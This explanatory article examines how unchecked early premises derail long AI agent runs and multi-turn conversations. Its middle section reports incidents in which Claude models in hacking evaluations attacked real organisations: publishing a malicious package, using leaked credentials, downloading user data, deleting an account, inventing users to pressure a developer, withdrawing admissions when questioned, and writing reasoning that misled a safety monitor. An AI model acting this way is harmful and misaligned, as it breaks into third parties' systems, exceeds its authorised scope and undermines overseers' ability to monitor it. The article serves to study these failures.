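# Early unexamined assumptions in long AI agent runs

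## What an agent run is and how an early assumption can govern it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result, and choosing again until the task is done or something stops it. People use agents to repair software, search the web, move data between systems, and answer questions that take many look-ups. A run is one attempt at a task, and some papers call its full record a trajectory. Near the start of a run, the agent often has to make assumptions about things nobody has spelled out, such as what the user meant by a word, what a file contains, or whether the machine it is working on is real or a test copy. If one of these assumptions is wrong and the agent never revisits it, the run can fail or do harm even if every later step is competent.

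### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called the harness (or, in some papers, the scaffold), builds the text the model reads, runs its tools and determines when to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A step is one pass through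 this cycle and consists of the model's reasoning, its action and the result.

Codex sends the whole prompt with every request. The service it calls also lets a request refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use this option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to let customers choose not to have their data stored. The model's only information about the run is therefore what the prompt contains, and each new prompt in a run normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence the model wrote at step 3 reappears word for word at step 4 and again at step 40, with nothing to show whether anyone checked it.

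The prompt cannot grow indefinitely because every model has a context window, a limit on the total text it can read and write in one call. When a run nears this limit, the harness can replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. The agent can also keep notes in a file outside the window to read later. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends both, along with the lighter measure of deleting the raw output of old tool calls. Deleting this output saves space, usually with little loss, but it can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in the prompt.

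### Premises and where they come from

A premise is anything the agent treats as true when it chooses later steps. Someone may have told the agent the premise ("last night's backup succeeded"), or the agent may have inferred it from evidence, such as a configuration file that indicates which version of a program the server runs. The agent may also have guessed a plausible value because it needed one and had none. A premise can be implicit in a line of code, such as one that adds five hours to a timestamp.

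The source of an assumption determines how the agent can check it. If the user was mistaken, rereading the user's message will only confirm the mistake, so the agent has to ask again or look at the system itself. An agent that inferred the assumption can reread the evidence and might interpret it better, but an agent that guessed has nothing to reread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in classifying where failed runs went wrong. Its classes include a brief that was defective from the outset, an observation that the agent misread or dropped, and a fact that it asserted without having observed anything. It also has classes for bad choices made on adequate information and for faults in tools or in handoffs between agents, so not every early error is a false premise.

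Guesses are easiest to catch just after a tool fails. Evaluators using the checklist in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, should look for places where a tool fails and the agent makes an assumption without acknowledging that it lacks the real data. They should then trace whether later steps treat the assumption as verified.

### A constructed example: the sales database

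In a hypothetical case, a shop in New York is open from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Its owner asks an agent to move the sales records to a new database and then produce daily sales totals. All times in the new database must be in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter. The old database already stores its times in UTC, but they aren't labeled as UTC.

At step 1 the agent lists the tables. At step 2 it finds that no time zone is given for the column that holds the time of each sale. At step 3 it reads ten rows from one January day, with times between 14:05 and 17:50. Since those are ordinary shop hours, the agent writes that the column is in local time. The sales actually took place between 9:05 and 12:50 local time, which are ordinary shop hours too. The ten rows fit both readings equally well, so the agent's assumption is part inference and part guess.

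From here on the work is good. The agent writes code that correctly converts New York time to UTC, adding five hours in winter and four in summer. It tests that a sale recorded at 19:12 comes out as 00:12 the next day, and the test passes. It confirms that both databases have the same number of rows and total revenue. It then computes daily totals from both, reading the old database's times as local and converting the new one's back to local, and the totals match to the cent. At step 50 it reports that the move is complete and the times verified.

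All the times in the new database are late, by five hours in winter and four in summer. In winter, any sale after seven in the evening counts towards the following day, so the last two hours of trade on 31 January appear in February's figures. The checks could not have found this error. The row count and revenue total are correct, but they don't depend on the times. The test's expected value came from the same premise as the code, and the comparison of daily totals applied that premise to both sides. A printed till receipt showing the hour of sale would have settled the question at step 3.

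Published failures come close to this. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 3,100 agent runs. One of its representative database failures is an early table that leaves out the filter for deleted records. All the later analyses reuse that table, so their results are too high. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) names agents' trust in their own tests as one of four causes of failure in coding work, and reports that those tests barely lower the chance of a miss. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an early guide for developers, says agents should get "ground truth" from their environment at each step. The invented agent got it fifty times, but never on the point that mattered.

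### Three places the premise now sits

By step 50 the premise is still in the conversation, in the agent's remark from step 3 near the top of the prompt. If the agent keeps notes, the premise is there too, probably as a flat statement such as "sale times: New York local". The agent has also built it into the conversion code, the test with its expected value of 00:12, the report, and every row of the new database.

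These places differ in how long they last. Starting a fresh session with an empty context clears the conversation but not the notes or files the agent is given to read. Rolling back to a saved state helps only if the state was saved before step 3. Notes also tend to lose the source of a claim, so "Probably local, judging by ten rows" becomes "local". Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend that stored evidence keep its source and its uncertainty through any summary, because a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified" changes the item's meaning without anyone noticing.

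Files may be the most troublesome, since a later step that opens the test will find what looks like independent support for the premise. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measures the effect of building on unchecked work and reports that after a single unverified mistake, an agent's failure rate on the next request rises by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling. Part of that rise occurs because the requests that follow a mistake are harder. But agents fail the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they start from the developers' own version of the code.

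### The arithmetic of a shared premise

Suppose a run has fifty steps, all of which must be right, and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty are right is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. At 69 steps, it drops below one half. Under these assumptions, the way to improve long runs is to make each step more reliable. At 99.9% per step, the chance of getting all fifty right rises to 95.1%.

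If the run also depends on a premise that the agent never revisits, and that premise has a 10% chance of being wrong and ruining the run, the chance of success becomes 0.9 × p⁵⁰, where p is the reliability of each step given a correct premise.

| Reliability of each step | All fifty steps right | With the 10% premise added |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 54.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 89.6% |
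| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Improving the later steps cannot raise the run's chance of success above 90%. If each of the fifty steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, halving the chance of a wrong premise from 10% to 5% raises the run's chance of success from 85.6% to 90.4%. Executing all fifty steps perfectly would raise it slightly less, to 90%.

Except for the last row, the figures in the table assume that steps succeed or fail independently of one another, given a correct premise. Real steps are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with two steps that depend on the same coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% success rate and so does the pair, although multiplication gives 25%. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still has a 50% rate, but the pair never succeeds. A shared premise resembles the first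 case because it makes steps tend to succeed or fail together. In the 85.6% case, an observer who did not know about the premise, and who counted every step built on a wrong one as a failure, would find each step right 89.9% of the time. Multiplying that rate across fifty steps would predict a success rate of about 0.5%.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the independence assumption on 19 models making chains of up to 20 dependent requests to online services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when they were tested singly. If successes were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from grading, which checks only a chain's final result and the earlier parts that later ones depend on. They also suggest that a model that handles the early part of an environment tends to handle the rest, so failures cluster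 in the same runs. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps therefore predicts real agents' performance poorly.

The 90% ceiling holds despite this objection. If a wrong premise always ruins the run, successful runs can only come from the 90% that began with a right one, regardless of how the remaining steps depend on each other. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the more general result that, when failures cluster by session, the success rate on very long chains tends towards the share of sessions that are good at every step. The ceiling does depend on the agent never revisiting the premise.

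Wang, Wen and colleagues model what happens when that condition is relaxed, using illustrative rather than measured values. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If runs can't recover from errors, about one in ten survives 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance per step of getting rid of it, about six in ten survive. These survival figures may be too high because the model holds the rate of new errors constant, and there is some evidence that models make more errors when their context already contains their own earlier ones, a tendency called self-conditioning.

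### Four ways to go wrong

Removing a false premise takes several separate actions, and an agent can fail at any of them. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore record separately where an error began, whether anything in the run contradicted it, whether anyone flagged it, what response followed, and whether the response removed the error. The sales database can illustrate four distinct failures. Suppose that at step 31 the agent counts the January sales by hour of the day. The table shows a block of sales between midnight and two in the morning, when the shop is shut, and none from then until two in the afternoon.

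1. Forming the premise. At step 3 the agent takes the times as local on the strength of ten rows that fit either reading. A question to the owner would have prevented everything after it.
2. Failing to notice contrary evidence. The hourly table is in the prompt, but the agent wanted it only to check that the counts add up, and it makes no mention of the sales after midnight.
3. Noticing without acting. The agent remarks that some sales fall outside opening hours, puts this down to late bookkeeping, and carries on with the conversion.
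4. Acting without removing the premise. The agent works out that the times are in UTC and takes the five hours out of the conversion code. It leaves the old test in place. The test still expects 00:12, so it now fails, and a few steps later the agent reads the failure as a bug in the new code and puts the five hours back.

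## Claude models that took real systems for a simulation

The agent in the sales-database example had to work out the time zone because nobody had told it. An agent can also get a false premise from its operator, the party that sets it up and writes its instructions. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally gave several of its Claude models a false premise while testing their hacking skills, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

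Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers the first three incidents. Anthropic searched for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. It had reached two of the organisations by publication, and neither had noticed the access.

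### A false statement in the instructions

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, a common test in which the agent must break into a machine and find a piece of secret text, the flag. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside evaluation partner, had left the environment connected. The prompt did not limit where a model could look for the flag. Anthropic wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products, though the models still had their safety training.

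A model that assumed it was in a simulation and strayed onto the open internet could explain whatever it found there as part of the test. Designers of such tests often add realistic detail, so a convincing company website did not prove that anything had gone wrong.

### How Mythos 5 dismissed its own doubt

Claude Mythos 5's run worries Anthropic most. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment of the incidents. Its researchers had reread the runs, questioned the models partway through, and replayed the runs from chosen points with altered evidence. The assessment numbers the steps, so readers can trace the belief from one step to the next.

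Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about step 30. By step 69 it had settled on a plan to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. At step 81 it remarked that the registry's defences against bots seemed like those of the real internet. At the next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then argued itself back into believing that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for a website's identity, and took this as a sign of a simulation. It also took the machines' date of 2026 as proof of staging.

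The certificate authorities were real. The date was also a poor clue that the system was simulated, because a model's training data ends before anyone uses the model, so the true date can easily look like the future.

Mythos 5 never revisited this conclusion in its remaining 1,800 steps. It spent hundreds of them trying to get an email address and a phone number to register, and it looked for money to pay for the phone number. At around step 1,400 it published the package. PyPI removed it within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise, and used credentials that one scanner had leaked to enter a security company's database.

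Under the four categories from the sales-database example, steps 81 and 82 count as noticing without acting. Most of the later steps are closer to failing to notice, because the model kept describing contrary evidence, often in detail, but no longer treated it as contrary.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly by showing separate copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results that way about 1% of the time, described them as part of the simulation 72% of the time, and otherwise did not address the question.

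This comparison exaggerates the gap. Anthropic asked the copies whether each result looked real, whereas the figures from the run count only remarks that the model volunteered. The model in the run had also been told that there was no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to lean towards thinking it was in a simulation. The copies saw the results without that instruction.

How strongly the model should have believed it was in a simulation depends on its starting odds and the evidence it then met. Suppose an agent starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation because its operator told it so, then sees a sign that is ten times likelier on the real internet. The odds drop to about 10 to 1, and the agent can still reasonably treat the sign as part of the exercise. After three independent signs of that strength, the odds are about 10 to 1 against a simulation. An agent can avoid this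 result by assuming a more elaborate simulation each time, as Mythos 5 did when it found several real web domains and wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same signs as the real one, so the only reason left to doubt it is that no one is likely to have built one.

### How much the stated belief mattered

Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The rate was about 15% by step 250. After the first compaction, near step 870, it fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model published the package. It jumped to about 40% after a second compaction. The assessment notes both shifts but does not explain why one compaction summary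 would lower the rate and the next would raise it.

The answers also depended on who seemed likely to read them. When Anthropic presented the question as a private note that no operator would read, the rate of acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

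These results and the replays make it doubtful that the false belief simply caused the attack. Anthropic restarted the run at step 67, just before the model committed to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the plan had depended on the belief, weakening the belief should have made the model less likely to go ahead. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route, but it still searched for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near certainty that a target was real before it would stop.

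Anthropic suspects that the model's earlier steps also made it more likely to continue, which it calls a "momentum effect". In another set of replays, its researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps followed it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. The method may exaggerate the effect, because each replay begins with the model's earlier misconduct in the context.

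Anthropic also examined 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. At 44 of those steps, the description suggested that the surroundings were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive.

The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to look for dangerous conduct. The monitor flagged about 1% of the steps in the full transcript. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

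### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 produced four of the six runs, all on the same exercise, in which the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 steps without finding the flag, then came across the real company's website and attacked that. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

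In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The September assessment suggests that the model no longer needed to believe in a simulation to continue, because it had come to treat the company as a permitted target. It did so because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. When questioned during the attack, it called the company real 89% of the time and claimed to have permission 75% of the time.

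The replays support the interpretation that Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission, and that evidence the company was real didn't change this assumption. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had been in business for years. A notice on the company's system barring access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site. A firm message from the operator cut the rate to zero.

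The premise was also easy to refute. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that it had no permission. In replays of the key moments, however, its own reasoning raised ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

### The internal research model

The third incident involved an unreleased research model of roughly the same ability as Mythos 5. After 24 hours, the test environment automatically shut down the machine the model was attacking. While looking for its target, the model ended up on the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it systematically tested whether the internet was real. It found that security certificates matched the genuine ones exactly and that some replies came back implausibly fast, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet.

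In this case the model weighed the evidence badly. In its reasoning, it classed 31% of what it found as signs of a real internet and 38% as signs of a simulated one, while a separate copy that judged the same items one at a time classed 66% as real. The model again concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of replays. In the original run, it then scanned the neighbouring addresses, assumed the machines there were other contestants' targets, and broke into one. At step 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

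In July Anthropic presented this as the encouraging case, but the September replays suggest that the stop was lucky. When restarted from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten steps gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred steps. If its decisions are correlated, as they often are within a run, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. It did find that the stop depended on the evidence, because replacing the company name with a fictitious one reduced the rate to zero.

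The fourth kind of failure, acting without removing the premise, appeared in replays of the testing period. When all the evidence was unmistakably real, the model attacked none of the real targets, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated. It had stopped believing that those particular machines were simulated but still assumed that a legitimate target existed.

This behavior changed when Anthropic added an instruction saying the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had broken down. In replays with this instruction, starting from the point where the target went down, the model quit within four steps every time.

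### An earlier model that tried to stop

In August, while assembling records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of runs that its July search had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to abort seven more times over the rest of the run.

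Unable to quit, the model found a machine belonging to an outside party, broke in, and read one person's personal information. Its reasoning never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. In 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected with the exercise, but it again did not act on what it had noticed. Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others and is less concerned about it, largely because the model tried to give up. After finding this run, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases as severe.

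### Whether the belief was reasonable

In July Anthropic argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they met were simulated. On this view the incidents were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models. The argument has some force, because an agent has to take its operator's word for many things it cannot check, and here the operator was wrong on a point that determined whether an action was practice or a crime. Anthropic also thought a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

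But in the same post, Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5's efforts to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed about its environment. This weakens the argument considerably. Being told that there is no internet access can justify a model's first step onto an unexpected network, but it is a poor reason to spend hundreds of steps looking for a phone number and the money to pay for it. By September Anthropic had largely dropped the defence. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased and their conduct as reckless, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

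Some of the bias may come from training. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model may lean towards assuming it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that its surroundings were simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. Anthropic also omitted from the final version some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and it now calls that a mistake.

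Mythos 5 did something similar in a separate incident that involved no misconfiguration. In late July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running its own capture-the-flag test and had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented users to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning from AISI's report, in which it judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". It still took the developers to be part of the exercise, so its assumption had narrowed from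 a simulated internet to a real internet with simulated people.

Anthropic's replays of that run, published on 23 October, suggest that the timing of a warning matters a great deal. Infobae reports that the model attacked in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when a warning about harm to real people was written into its own notes before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real. Anthropic argues that the model's progress notes made the chosen path look already validated. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI's researchers told the model that the person under attack was real and had nothing to do with the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The two findings may be compatible if AISI's warnings came after the model had committed to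 the attack.

### Comparing the models

Anthropic warned in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. It added that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, since only the newest of the three models had stopped. The 5.5% figure removes most of the support for that interpretation. The models also had different exercises and different evidence, so the incidents cannot be used to determine whether the model or the situation caused the difference in behavior.

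The September assessment is a fairer test because it placed nine models at the same decision points. At the point where Mythos 5 had originally committed to its package, it held back about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine, while the newer Claude Opus 5 always held back. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model had acted against its neighbours. A model's rank depends heavily on the situation, and each replay covers only a single step from another model's history.

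Anthropic also built simulated exercises that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model believed its situation was fake in some way. The models were right, so these figures are limited evidence of how they would act on the real internet.

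### Outside review

Nearly all of this is Anthropic's account of its own products. The company has an interest in how readers divide the blame between the set-up and the model, and its first account was favourable to the models. Its September revision went against that interest, which is a reason to give the later findings more weight. Those findings still rely heavily on AI graders that Anthropic designed, and its staff could not check every judgement by hand.

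Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can examine it. It has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. On 5 November, METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

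## Conversations in which the request arrives in pieces

Claude Mythos 5 began with a false statement from its operator, but a more ordinary source of early error is an incomplete request, because the model fills the gap with a guess. Laban and Hayashi (2025) isolated the effect of such guesses in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same information either in one message or spread over several. They tested chat models without tools, so a step here is one turn, meaning a user's message and the model's reply. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the information came in pieces.

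### Splitting an instruction

Laban and Hayashi started from complete instructions in existing tests. One is an arithmetic problem about a boy named Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model has to work out when he will have 60. Split up, the problem becomes five short messages, which the paper calls shards:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
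2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60 of them.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the rest make sense in any order.

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and eight melt, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 in five hours. A model that answers after the fourth piece of the request will probably say three hours, which is correct given the information so far. When the fifth piece adds the melting, the model has to redo the calculation from the start. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might work out that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add the 1.2 hours Jay needs to make 24 more, and get 4.2 hours. That is too short because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

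GPT-4o split each instruction into separate pieces of information and rewrote each piece to stand alone. Laban and Hayashi then tested models on the rejoined pieces, both in order and shuffled. They kept an instruction only if models scored at least 80% as well on the rejoined pieces as on the original, and they checked every instruction by hand.

In these conversations, a second model plays the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn, whichever fits best, so if the tested model asks how fast Jay works, the reply should give his speed. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The software scores every full answer the tested model gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. A model that guesses early therefore gets several tries, which should help it.

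The rewriting might have lost information or made the problem harder to read. To check this, Laban and Hayashi also gave models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. Scores on the list averaged 95.1% of those on the original instruction, so most of the 39% drop comes from spreading the pieces over turns rather than from the change in wording.

### The size of the drop

The experiment covered 15 models from eight developers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models worked on 600 instructions across six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling online services, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. With ten runs per instruction in each condition, this came to more than 200,000 conversations.

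Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. The 39% drop is relative and averaged over models and tasks. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. Stronger and weaker models lost about the same share of their scores. Two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and Laban and Hayashi suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions.

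Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. In a smaller test with two models and 31 instructions, going from two pieces to eight made little further difference. Translation showed no clear drop in performance. In that test, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation intact. The problem seems to arise only in tasks where a late piece changes the whole answer, as the melting does in Jay's case.

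The drop is smaller in models from 2026 but still substantial. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, reran the comparison on the same six tasks and scored results from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. The test did not include the largest recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

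### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model has become worse at a task or that its results vary more from run to run. Laban and Hayashi tried to separate the two. For each instruction they took the scores S₁ to S_N from N = 10 runs, each between 0 and 100, and computed three measures:

- Average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
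- Unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same split instruction averaged about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but become less consistent.

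The way the measures are defined partly produces this conclusion. Answers in four of the six tasks are either right or wrong, so each run scores 0 or 100. If a model solves the complete instruction in ten runs out of ten and the split version in seven, its average falls from 100 to 70, its aptitude stays at 100, and its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Almost any moderate fall in the success rate will look like unreliability, whatever caused it. The results do show that models can often solve the split version, so the conversation must usually contain what they need.

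Some of the variation comes from randomness in how models choose words, which developers can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. At the lowest setting, unreliability fell to 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini when the instructions were complete, but it stayed near 30 for both when the instructions were split, even with the simulated user at the lowest setting too. Even at that setting, a language model can give different answers to the same input, and Laban and Hayashi think a one-word difference in an early turn can grow over later turns.

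### Early answers and their effects

On most of the tasks, models nearly always offered a full answer in the first turn. The timing varied enough to compare only in Python and arithmetic. Conversations there averaged 30.9 points when the first answer came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models did better in the latest group than in the earliest. This is a correlation, since the models chose when to answer, and an instruction that leads to a quick answer may be harder in other ways.

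The answers also grew longer with each attempt on most tasks. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer on average when the instruction arrived in pieces than when the model received it all at once. This is consistent with models adding to their old answers instead of starting again.

Laban and Hayashi provide better evidence by testing a remedy on two models and four tasks. In one version, the user restates every piece of the request in a final message. In the other, the user repeats all the earlier pieces at every turn.

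| Average score | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All earlier pieces restated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 52% of GPT-4o's. Restating at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively, though the paper's text gives a range of 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o. Restating at the end is hard to use in practice because a system doesn't know which message will be the user's last.

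The final restatement contains the same information as the single list, yet when the old conversation came before it, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower. Something in the earlier turns must have lowered the scores even though the models had all the information.

Li and colleagues tested whether the harm comes from the model's own replies. They took finished conversations and replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", but kept the user's messages. The same model then wrote its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but individual results changed much more, in both directions. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures. Scores rose by 0.223 for calls to online services and fell by 0.133 for Python. Some of these changes are probably due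 to chance, because reruns of the same edit did not always give the same result.

They also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one of these edits improved the result, though some of those improvements would be luck because each conversation had about six replies to try. Early replies were only slightly more likely than late ones to be harmful. Two-thirds of the conversations that improved had more than one reply whose removal helped. A single wrong turn near the start explains some of these failures, but many conversations seem to have had harmful replies in several places.

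### The dispute over the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the models are at fault. They divide the chance of a given response into two parts:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a clear request, and the second is its ability to work out what the request is. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the second factor. They consider an early guess sensible, because training rewards models for being helpful and users dislike endless questions. The model fills the gaps with what an average user would want, but the actual user wants something else. They argue that larger models or better training alone cannot fix this, because the missing information is not in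 the conversation.

The proposed remedy is a mediator, a separate model call that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model draws up by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions behind them. On four tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 48.5% with split instructions, 72.6% with the mediator and just over 90% with complete instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6%, 73.9% and 86.9% under the same three conditions. The mediator recovered somewhat more than half of the points each model lost when its instructions were split.

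It also did much better than two simpler remedies on GPT-4o-mini. Summarising the conversation brought the score to only 54.7%, and a memory tool that stores facts about the user brought it to 56.5%. If the errors came only from losing what the user had said, the memory tool should have helped more. This supports the view that the models have the facts but combine them wrongly.

The mediator's success is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. By the last turn, the simulated user has revealed everything, so the point about missing information applies only to earlier turns. In the earlier study, GPT-4o-mini also scored 84.4% when it received the pieces as a plain list, well above its score with the mediator, so joining the user's messages may work better than interpreting them. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues put the pieces in a more logical order and removed a few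 instructions from the test, but the two studies' scores for split instructions are close.

One of the mediator's example rules, to take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies, gives a further reason for doubt. Much of the improvement may come from discarding the model's early guesses, as Laban and Hayashi would predict. The simulated user has hardly any personal habits to learn, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the users in such tests behave much alike.

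They also cite a loss of about 60% in models of every size as proof that scale does not help. They seem to have misread the figure, because the models in the original study kept roughly 60% of their scores. The share was similar across models, but this alone doesn't show why.

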